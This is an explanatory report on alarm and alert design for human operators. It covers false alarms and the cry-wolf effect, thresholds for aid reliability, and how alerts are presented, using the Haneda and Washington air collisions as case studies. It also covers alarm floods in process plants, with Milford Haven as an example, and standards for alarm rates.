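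The answer also depends on whether operators can see the raw data, meaning the readings the system bases its alerts on. In all these experiments they could, so they had a chance of catching what the aid missed. A freezer owner at work can't see her thermometer, so nobody will catch what the alarm misses. False alarms also burden her more, because she can only check one by driving home.

Workload affects how operators respond to both false alarms and misses. An operator with time to spare can check every alert and still glance at the gauges between alerts. A busy operator has to neglect something, and the experiments suggest that false alarms lead her to neglect alerts, while misses lead her to neglect her other work. Which error is worse depends on the job. Slightly worse steering of a joystick target is acceptable if the operator detects more failures, but a pilot who neglects flying to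 watch a gauge may crash.

A better experiment would test one detector at several thresholds, make its false alarms and misses equally noticeable, and use much rarer hazards. It would also vary the operators' workload and their access to the raw data, and measure the resulting harm, not just response times and tracking errors. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which well under half the alerts are true, because the cry-wolf effect may be much stronger there.

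### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after many false alarms, in which operators respond more slowly or stop responding. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1983 book about it, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. The problem is widespread because designers usually prefer low thresholds, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach.

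When alarms are often false, operators usually answer fewer of them rather than ignoring them all. James Bliss and colleagues found in the 1990s that most people answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, so if they expect half to be true, they answer about half. This habit is called probability matching.

Matching the share of alarms checked to the share that are true is a poor strategy when all the alarms sound alike, because either every alarm is worth checking or none is. About one freezer beep in seven is true, and if the owner checks every time, errors cost her about $25 over 200 nights. If she checks only one beep in seven, chosen at random, errors cost her about $98, since the beeps still wake her and she still loses most of the food. Without an alarm, she would lose $100. Matching makes more sense if she has some way to tell which beeps are likely to be true, such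 as having heard someone take food from the freezer at midnight.

Even one false alarm may slow people's responses to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested warnings that tell drivers to make way for an approaching emergency vehicle. By the third event, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster than those who had received one or two false ones, and it made no difference whether they had received one or two. But these drivers had received only two earlier warnings, so a single false alarm was a large part of their experience. It would probably matter less after fifty true warnings.

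Other driving experiments have found no simple relationship between a warning system's reliability and how drivers respond. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. It also cites two simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally with collision warnings that had different false-alarm rates.

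The best counter-evidence comes from real air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from around 495 alerts that warned controllers of a possible mid-air conflict. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, and the figure ranged from 28 to 58 percent. The data came from five facilities, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same research.

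Controllers at facilities with more false alerts neither missed more true alerts nor responded to them later, which is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. They left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were evidently not waiting for it.

This is strong evidence because it describes professionals doing their ordinary work. But five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, and even the least reliable alert among them was fairly good for a rare hazard. Elsewhere the proportion of true alerts can be far lower. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports on 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, so a controller there could ignore every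 alert for months without being wrong.

### Why some false alarms do little harm

Controllers can usually see why a false conflict alert sounded, because both aircraft are on their screen. They may already have told one of the pilots to turn, in which case the alert confirms what they know. They can dismiss it after a brief look, and it gives them no reason to think the system is broken.

Many unanswered alerts don't indicate distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which analysed alerts at several kinds of US facility, found that controllers didn't respond to most of them and that many were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and controllers' responses to estimate how many were nuisances. At the centres that handle en route aircraft, they estimated that 62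 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

These figures measure how often controllers could do without the alerts, but not whether they would respond to an alert about something they had overlooked. Wickens and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their radar study by separating true alerts from false ones. They also found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less when it did. This is worrying because controllers most need alerts for these conflicts. The researchers saw no need to change the alerting rules substantially, but suggested modifying the system to deal with such conflicts.

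False alarms can make operators less vulnerable to misses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites a study in which drivers used to an unreliable warning coped better when it missed a critical event than drivers used to a perfect one. They had learned to ignore the warning, so its silence didn't mislead them. That's a poor reason to add false alarms, since a warning that everyone ignores could be removed, but it shows the danger of testing only how people respond when an alert works.

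A false alarm is therefore least harmful when the operator can check it quickly, understands why it happened and would have been watching the hazard anyway. The Tempe operator did not meet the last condition, because she was supposed to be watching the road but wasn't. If Uber's software had often alerted her to harmless objects, she could have checked each one by looking up, but she might also have learned to keep looking at the console.

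### Is an aid that is right less than 70 percent of the time worse than none?

Designers sometimes quote a rule that an automated aid must be right at least 70 percent of the time to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon, who pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies. In each, people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, had access to the raw data, and knew or could learn that the aid made errors.

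According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score, such as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, 0 if there was no significant difference and −1 if they did significantly worse. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

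This scoring discards a lot of information, because a small effect in a large study can count for more than a large effect in a small one. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes. They excluded several studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

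The dividing line also depends heavily on one group of researchers. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both were by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues, using similar tasks. Without those two studies, the dividing line could not be estimated.

Aids of similar reliability had very different effects. In a visual search task, an aid that was right 67 percent of the time produced some of the largest benefits in the analysis. Another aid with the same reliability made almost no difference for certified air traffic controllers. The false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment with the difficult gauge was right 60 percent of the time and did great harm. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85 and 96 percent reliability improved people's performance, while one with 60 percent reliability did not. Their results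 are compatible with a threshold between 60 and 85 percent, but they don't show that aids below it make performance worse.

A more basic problem is that the percentage of correct decisions depends on how many easy cases the evaluator counts. A freezer alarm that never beeps could score 99.5 percent this way. Rein and colleagues found the same problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, an FAA tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The same tool comfortably passed their 65 percent mark if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly predicted no conflict, but failed if they counted none of those pairs.

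They hoped that the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, would work better because it ignores correct silences, but they found no reliable relationship between it and how much an aid helped people. The share of true alerts may still matter, since the studies were few and their tasks varied so much, but the published experiments can't be used to set a minimum acceptable value.

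A poor aid can do harm partly because people don't ignore it completely. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with about a third of its false alarms, even though they knew it gave them. Each alert also interrupts the operator, and deciding whether to believe it takes time she could have spent looking at the gauge.

The 70 percent rule is useful as a reminder that a mediocre aid can make a busy person worse at the job, but it is a bad test of whether an aid is good enough. A designer would learn much more by comparing how well operators do their real task with and without the aid.

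### From students to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from students and other volunteers. Of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, one tested certified controllers, one pilots and one experienced drivers.

The tasks differ from real supervision even more than the people do. In the experiment with the difficult gauge, students completed 50 minutes of trials in which a failure occurred every minute on average, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right. A plant operator may wait a year for a serious failure and never find out when the alarm missed a problem. Wickens and Colcombe add that their tracking task probably demanded more visual attention than real flying, and that conflicts were much more common than in real airspace.

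These differences could make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker outside the laboratory. When hazards are rare, most alerts are false, which should strengthen the effect. But professionals know their equipment and have much more to lose by ignoring a true alert. They may also recognise a familiar false alarm at a glance, whereas a student has had less than an hour to learn what the system gets wrong.

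The general pattern probably carries over, since there is no obvious reason why busy professionals wouldn't also look later at alerts that are usually false, or watch a gauge more closely when its alarm has missed failures. But the sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over, so a hospital can't use a 12-second delay in a drone simulator to predict how long its nurses will take.

Organisations can measure their own operators' responses by recording every alert, what the operator did and when, as Wickens and colleagues did with radar tracks. They then need to compare responses to true alerts between sites or periods with different false-alarm rates. This comparison was possible with the US data because more than half of the 495 alerts were true. The West African data contain only two true alerts in 11 months, far too few to show whether controllers there had become slower to respond.

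## Making an alert noticed and understood

An operator who trusts her alerts still has to notice each one and work out what it means, often while she is busy with something else. How well she does this depends on whether she hears, sees or feels the alert, how urgent it seems and what information it gives about the problem. How alerts were presented became an issue in two recent aircraft collisions, at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024 and near Washington in January 2025. In both, a monitoring system detected the danger and alerted air traffic controllers before the crash.

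### Sound, sight and touch

A sound can reach people whichever way they are looking. In the takeover studies, drivers also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone. But a beep conveys little, and operators can't check it after it stops. A message on a screen can explain the problem and stay there until someone deals with it, but only people who look at the screen will see it. Vibration works in noisy places and doesn't disturb anyone else, but the operator has to be touching the part that vibrates. Many airliners shake the control column when the wings are close to stalling, so pilots feel the alert in the hands they use to respond.

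A designer can combine these. The freezer could beep to get its owner's attention and show "door open" on a panel, so that she knows what to do when she gets there.

People can miss even a loud alarm when they are busy. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais et al., 2014), 28 pilots made two simulated landings, with an alarm during each. All of them noticed it during the ordinary landing. In the other landing they were dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and 11 of them didn't report the alarm or respond to it properly. Since the same pilots heard the alarm when they were less busy, making it louder might not have helped much. Designers should test an alarm on people who are as busy as they would be in an emergency.

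Operators also struggle to remember what many different sounds mean. In *Audibility and Identification of Auditory Alarms in the Operating Room and Intensive Care Unit*, Momtahan, Hétu and Tansley (1993) found that operating-room staff could identify only 10 to 15 of 26 alarms on average. Sounds are better at conveying urgency. In *Improving Auditory Warning Design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) found that listeners judged faster and higher-pitched sounds to be more urgent. It therefore makes sense to use a few distinct sounds for different levels of urgency and leave the details to speech or text.

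### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The US rule on alerts in airliner cockpits, 14 CFR 25.1322, defines three levels. The last column of the table adds a freezer's equivalent.

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Freezer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Door open, food about to thaw |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | Compressor stopped, food safe until evening |
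| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Ice building up inside |

The levels depend on how soon the crew must act, not on how much harm the problem could do. A dead compressor could spoil everything in a freezer, but if the food will stay frozen all day, a caution is enough. The level can change with time, so by evening the same failure calls for a warning.

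Cockpit warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing with a light and a chime. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence them, unless they need to be continuous, and an alert must disappear when the condition ends. Designers must also limit the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, because a red light signals danger less clearly on a panel full of red labels.

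The rule also covers faulty alerts. Pilots must have a way to silence an alert that is malfunctioning and distracting them, but it must not be so easy to reach that they use it by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then clearly show that the alert is off, because pilots could otherwise take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

Colour-coding alerts by priority works only if designers use red sparingly. Each engineer may naturally want the failure of their own component to trigger a red warning. If most alerts are red, the colour no longer helps an operator decide what to do first.

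### What is wrong and what to do

The cockpit rule also requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. The ground proximity warning "Terrain, terrain, pull up" states the problem and the action. When a freezer only beeps, someone has to find out what is wrong before deciding what to do.

Telling an operator what to do saves her time but makes a wrong diagnosis more dangerous. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with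 no aid, particularly if the display had told them how to respond.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a description may be safer than an instruction unless the system is perfectly reliable. This assumes the operator has time to use the description. TCAS gives instructions because pilots may not have time to work out the right manoeuvre. When there is more time, an alert can describe what the system has found and let the operator choose the remedy.

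### Showing how sure the system is

Most alarms sound the same whether the evidence barely crosses the threshold or is overwhelming. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that also show how likely the hazard is, which engineers now call likelihood alarms. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for signs of a problem. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a problem was, using colour or synthetic speech. The researchers found that these graded alarms could improve performance on both tasks and help people divide their attention, without necessarily adding to their mental load.

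Suppose the freezer beeped softly for readings between −14.1 °C, its best single threshold, and −12 °C, and loudly for anything warmer. Its owner would hear the following in 200 nights on average, given the bell curves and base rate used earlier.

| Alarm | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft beep | 0.35 | 4.8 | About 1 in 15 |
| Loud beep | 0.50 | 0.27 | About 2 in 3 |

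If every alert used the same beep, she would know only that about one in seven is true. With a loud beep and a soft one, she can run downstairs for the loud one and check the temperature on her phone for the soft one. The two beeps give her more of the sensor's information without any change to the sensor.

She might start to ignore soft beeps altogether. If she did, she would deal with only 50 percent of open doors instead of 85 percent, because about two in five of the open doors that the freezer detects produce only a soft beep. The response to a likelihood alarm's lower level therefore needs to be easy enough for people to keep doing it.

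Some later experiments support grading alerts by likelihood. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones among people who were also doing another task. Participants with likelihood alarms trusted the system more, complied more and did better on both tasks. When participants could check alerts against the raw data, doing so worsened performance on the other task for those with ordinary alarms, but not for those with likelihood alarms.

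*Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) reports a similar benefit in a driving simulator. Warnings that grew stronger with the danger gave drivers a larger safety margin than single-stage warnings, and fewer drivers responded inappropriately to nuisance warnings.

Other tests found no benefit. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, a three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, with advice from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. The aid also showed the strength of its evidence in one of several formats. The format made no difference, and participants still used the aid much less than they should have.

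Grading an alarm probably helps most when the operator can do something different at each level, such as skipping a check she would otherwise have made. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had no other task to get back to, so knowing that the aid's confidence was high couldn't save them much time. But the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study were busy, so this doesn't explain that result, and a designer should test a graded alarm against a simple one before assuming it is better.

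A designer whose alerts show both how likely a problem is and how urgent it is also needs to keep the two distinct. If a freezer shows a yellow light, its owner could take it to mean that the door is probably shut, or that the door is certainly open but the food is still safe. She might reasonably go back to bed in the first case but not in the second.

### Haneda: a yellow runway and no sound

At about 5:47 p.m. on 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Haneda and hit a Japan Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it. The most detailed official account so far is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) from the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB).

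Haneda's control tower had a system that monitored the runways for conflicts. If an airliner was due to cross the start of the runway within 48 seconds and another aircraft was already past the holding line, the system turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels. On the evening of the crash, it displayed this warning from 17:46:20 to 17:47:28 without making a sound.

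The controller responsible for the runway, whom the JTSB calls Tower East, did not know afterwards whether a warning had appeared. Two colleagues did not recall one. Tower East had five aircraft to handle, was watching others on the taxiways and had just declined a request to bring arriving aircraft closer together. Tower controllers also spend much of their time looking out of the window, so a silent change of colour on a screen is a poor way to alert them.

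The warning at Haneda left much more time to act than the alert in Tempe. A controller who noticed it even half a minute late should still have had time to tell the airliner to abandon its landing. The US cockpit rule, which doesn't apply to control towers, would require a red warning that reaches people through two senses for a conflict like this. The warning at Haneda was only visual, and it appeared in the colour used for cautions.

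But a sound alone might not have been enough, because the controllers had little trust in the system. Its designers had allowed for errors in measuring aircraft positions, so it sometimes warned when two aircraft were not using the runway at once. It also warned about overlaps that were a safe part of normal operations. Tower East found it hard to rely on, partly for this reason and partly because it was silent. Another controller normally did not expect to act on a warning.

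According to the JTSB, the tower's controllers had no rules for responding to the warning, no formal training on it and no material explaining how it worked. The warning therefore failed the HSE test that every alarm should have a defined response. If the tower had required Tower East to look at the runway after every warning, a false one would have taken a few seconds to check.

*Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026), an editorial in The Japan News, argues that the controller neglected a duty by not keeping aircraft safely apart. The controller was responsible for the runway, but that doesn't explain why three people in the same tower had no memory of the warning. The JTSB's second interim report (2025) points to an older problem. In 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in flight after controllers had received a conflict alert. Investigators found at the time that controllers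 had no rules for responding to the alert and hadn't been taught that it might not always work as designed. The JTSB is now examining whether the aviation authority had an effective way to learn from controllers' experience with new systems.

A controller at the separate radar facility saw on a display that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, and wondered whether the airliner would abandon its landing. The controller asked Tower East about the airliner. Tower East heard the question but couldn't learn from it that another aircraft was on the runway. "There's an aircraft on 34R" would have been clearer, though the controller had no particular reason to think the tower didn't know.

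A better warning might have prevented the crash, but the investigation has not established why each controller missed this one. The JTSB identifies two other main factors: the Coast Guard crew thought they had clearance to enter the runway, and the airliner's pilots didn't see the Coast Guard plane until just before impact. The investigation was still under way in September 2026, according to *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), Japan's paper for an aviation conference.

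### What Japan changed

Japan's transport ministry first assigned someone to watch the radar display constantly. On 31 October 2024 it added a sound to the warning, revised its procedures and ended the constant watch, according to its progress report of December 2025. It also planned to add a second warning by March 2026, with its own display and sound, for more imminent danger. Controllers would respond to the original warning by checking the runway and to the new one by telling the approaching aircraft to go around.

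These two levels are a clear improvement because each has its own response. The JTSB notes that the tower run by Japan's defence ministry at Chitose airport had already been using three different sounds for different degrees of risk since 2013.

Adding a sound to an unreliable warning can also do harm, because controllers can't avoid hearing the false alerts, which may cause the cry-wolf effect. MLIT adjusted the system's detection area for each airport and chose the type and volume of the sounds to suit the tower. The ministry could judge whether that is enough by using the system's logs to measure how many of the new alerts needed a response.

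The ministry also created a post for a controller who coordinates arrivals and departures, so that the runway controller has more time to watch the aircraft. Staff told the ministry in November 2025 that the coordinator served as a second pair of eyes. Since 31 March 2026, vehicles that enter runways at major airports have had to carry position transmitters. These help the monitor detect conflicts such as the one at New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March, when a landing airliner hit a fire engine (JTTRI, 2026).

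Japan also plans to install more runway status lights, which turn red to show pilots that a runway is in use. They work independently of the controller's instructions. The first on the runway where the crash happened should come into use around March 2028. Such a light could have warned the Coast Guard crew of their mistake directly, without relying on a controller to notice a warning and pass it on.

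### Washington: the same alert for every conflict

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The controller responded after an alert sounded, but his response didn't separate the aircraft. NTSB chair Homendy presented the analysis from the agency's final report in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

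About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. They replied that they could see it and would keep clear of it themselves, an arrangement called visual separation. The controller approved this and turned to other traffic. He was doing two jobs that the tower could have split between two people, and he was soon handling 12 aircraft.

| Time before collision | What happened |
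|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | Helicopter crew report seeing the jet |
| About 90 seconds | Controller's traffic rises to 12 aircraft |
| About 20 seconds | Conflict alert is audible in the tower |
| Less than 2 seconds later | Controller asks whether the crew can see the jet |
| 3 seconds after that | Controller tells them to pass behind it |

The crew didn't hear the words "pass behind that" because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked those words. The crew replied that they had the aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation. The controller agreed and was talking to the crew of another aircraft when the collision happened.

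In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Wilson (2026) explained that the conflict alert used both sound and a visual signal, but sounded and looked the same however severe the conflict was. It also activated often at this airport, and Wilson was concerned that controllers could become desensitised and respond to it less. This can happen even if the alerts are technically correct. Helicopters regularly passed close to airliners at the airport under visual separation, and the system couldn't detect whether the pilots had the right aircraft in sight.

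There is little direct evidence that desensitisation affected this controller. He spoke to the helicopter's crew within two seconds, and he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan of the traffic. The responses of the others in the tower were less clear. His assistant heard the alert while writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor, who had been working for more than four hours, didn't remember it.

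The controller's next action is better evidence of a problem with how the alert was presented. FAA rules called for him to issue a safety alert, telling a crew where the other aircraft was and, if feasible, what to do immediately. Instead he asked whether the crew could see the jet, which Homendy argues took less mental effort under a heavy workload. That question would have been adequate for another routine pass, and the alert gave him no sign that this pass was more dangerous than those that had set off the other alerts he had heard.

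Wilson proposed clearer cues about severity, to reduce mental effort and speed up the response. The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about the conflict alert. A stronger alert might have led this controller to issue an instruction instead of a question. It would help even more if his display also showed the information he needed for that instruction, such as each aircraft's position and a safe direction to turn. But a suggested turn would have to be reliable, because the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study did badly when given wrong instructions.

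If the controller had needed five seconds to understand the alert and speak, and the pilots another five to respond, only about ten seconds would have remained to move the aircraft apart. The NTSB concluded that a proper safety alert could still have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. Without an alert, the controller might have taken much longer to notice the danger. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

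The alert's design was only a small part of what went wrong. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes a helicopter route that ran directly beneath an approach path, and years of reported close encounters that the FAA had not done enough to address. A later Army report also found many systemic breakdowns, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026). The controller should not have needed an alert to correct these problems, though a clearer one would have given him a better last chance to do so.

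### The instruction the pilots never received

The jet also carried TCAS. Its crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. TCAS did not then issue a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend, because it withholds these below about 1,000 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

There are good reasons for the restriction. An instruction to descend could lead pilots to fly an airliner into the ground, and aircraft near an airport are often close together without being in danger. But the restriction removes the clearest and most useful alert where pilots have the least time to work out a response themselves. In this case, the pilots were landing at night, and the controller had never told them about the helicopter.

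The NTSB found that a newer collision-avoidance system, which uses ADS-B In to receive the positions other aircraft broadcast, could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. That is about three times as much warning as the crew had, and better position information would have made the helicopter easier to find. But the figure is an estimate of when the equipment could have sounded an alert, so it doesn't show that the pilots would have avoided the collision. An alert that early could also have seemed routine at an airport with so much helicopter traffic.

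UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* reports that in November 2026 a National Academies review recommended faster work on collision-avoidance systems for helicopters, and priority for ADS-B In displays and alerts in aircraft that can't have such systems. It also reports that the FAA had already stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart, horizontally or vertically. This should also make conflict alerts more meaningful, because a helicopter passing close to an airliner is no longer routine.

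## Too many alerts at once, and how to reduce them

A refinery operator may get hundreds of alarms in the ten minutes after a fault. She can't deal with them all, even if each one is true, clear and well timed. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, and considers it over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

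### Why alarms accumulate

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) says in its widely used guide to alarm systems that an alarm is too often an afterthought. Somebody realises that part of the process could go badly wrong and adds an alarm for it, then somebody else does the same elsewhere. Each alarm on an old control panel needed its own lamp and wiring, but an engineer can add one to a modern control system in minutes. Alarms tend to stay because an engineer who removes one may have to explain the decision after an accident.

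Each designer also considers only one alarm at a time. Atkinson (2015) points out in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that a process control system may have thousands. Suppose an operator has 3,000, and each sounds once a week. The designer of any one alarm could reasonably think that rate harmless, but the operator would get nearly 430 alarms a day, or about three every ten minutes, day and night.

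In practice the alarms would not arrive evenly, because one fault can trigger many of them. If a house loses power, the freezer, the fridge, the boiler and the fish tank may all start beeping. Every beep is correct, but the owner needs only one message. In a plant, a stopped pump can set off alarms for low flow and pressure downstream, a low level in the tank it feeds and a high level in the tank it draws from. Testing each alarm separately won't reveal this problem.

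### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff then faced five hours of what HSE calls a barrage of alarms. Liquid kept entering a vessel but couldn't leave it because a control valve was shut. The control system showed that valve as open. The excess liquid overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

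HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* counts 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, for two operators. That is one every 2.4 seconds.

More liquid was going into the vessel than was coming out, but the alarms obscured this. To notice it, the operators would have had to compare flows in different parts of the plant while new alarms arrived every few seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises the control-room screens for not giving an overview of the process, and finds that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

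Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to make that comparison, but might not have prompted them to make it. An overview screen would have helped more directly. HSE also found inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators can shut a plant down without understanding every alarm, so a rule to shut down when a flood of alarms persists could protect them from a fault they can't diagnose.

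Operators can learn to ignore alarms even without a flood of them. At a gas plant in Australia that exploded in 1998, operators routinely ignored 300 to 400 alarms a day, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group. That is only two or three every ten minutes, which is not unusual for the industry, though one incident at the plant produced 8,500.

### How many alarms are too many?

EEMUA first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the guide's original limits on the number of alarms one operator gets in ten minutes.

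| EEMUA's assessment | Average in normal operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or manageable | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 10 |
| Over-demanding or hard to cope with | 5 to 10 | 20 to 100 |
| Unacceptable or excessive | More than 10 | More than 100 |

The 1999 guide left some gaps between its categories. For example, no category covered 10 to 20 alarms after an upset, which is a serious disturbance to the process. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), also has sections on alerts, events and prompts, which it treats as separate from alarms. So in EEMUA's usage, an "alert" is a lesser signal than an alarm.

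The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 have similar limits. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, their targets are about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in any ten minutes. Alarm floods should occupy less than 1 percent of the time, and fewer than five alarms should be stale. About 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high.

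### What the limits rest on

Atkinson traces much of the EEMUA 191 guide to a 1990s HSE survey of the chemical and power industries, which found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. The survey is good evidence that operators received more alarms than the guide later recommended, but the average number they received doesn't show how many they could handle.

Better evidence for the upset limit came later, from a 2004 study described by Reising and Montgomery. The researchers used video of operators dealing with upsets in realistic training simulators. From what the operators did and how long it took, they estimated that each alarm requires about 49 seconds of work. Earlier research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time available, which limits an operator to about one alarm a minute (49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds).

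At 49 seconds each, 20 alarms in ten minutes would take more than 16 minutes to handle, so the operator would have finished only about 12 when the ten minutes were up. Even ten alarms are a problem if they arrive together, as alarms from a single fault often do, because she wouldn't start on the last one for more than seven minutes. If that one is the most urgent, she will get to it too late, even though the plant has met the limit.

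Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests of that question by a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors. In the first experiments, university students handled one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Performance was flat up to ten, but at 20 the alarms began to queue, according to Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), a thesis on a simulated liquid pipeline, calls the drop in performance between ten and 20 severe. These experiments didn't test any rate in between, so they can't show where in that range performance starts to drop.

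Longer sessions suggested that operators can handle more alarms. Control Global reports that in one-hour sessions at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, response times rose slightly, and marked queues formed only at 30. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes a study in which pipeline operators ran six one-hour scenarios at the same rates. At 25 alarms per ten minutes, a person has 24 seconds for each, half the time in the refinery estimate. The simulated pipeline alarms were probably quicker to deal with, so a limit that suits one plant may be wrong for another. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* found that operators' actual workloads didn't match the standards, and called for a review of both the limits and what counts as an alarm.

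The evidence for the normal limit of one alarm in ten minutes is weaker. Students did as well with ten alarms in ten minutes as with one, so the limit can't mark the point where people stop coping. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies it by assuming that operators need about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Operators also have other work to do, and the Centre warns that they will stop believing alarms if they get too many when the plant is stable. These are good reasons for a low limit, but they don't show that it should be one alarm rather than two.

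Few plants meet both limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, and the overall average was 2.3 per ten minutes, close to the rate at the Australian gas plant. None stayed within the upset limit, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies' other consoles were probably worse, because the companies acknowledged that their better consoles were more likely to be in the study. Reising and Montgomery worked for an automation vendor and an oil company, so they had an interest in the subject, but the results don't make either industry look good.

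### Rationalisation, one alarm at a time

Engineers reduce alarms through rationalisation, a review of whether each alarm is needed. The review team lists every alarm and asks what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long she has to do it. The team then keeps the alarm, changes its priority or removes it. It removes any alarm that requires no action from the operator.

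The table shows how this might work for a storage tank that overflows when its level reaches 100 percent.

| Proposed alarm | If nobody responds | Operator's action | Time available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level above 85% | Nothing yet | None | – | Remove, and show the level on a screen |
| Level above 90% | Tank overflows | Stop the pumps | 4 to 10 minutes | Keep, high priority |
| Level above 99% | Tank overflows | Stop the pumps | A minute or less | Replace with an automatic cut-off |
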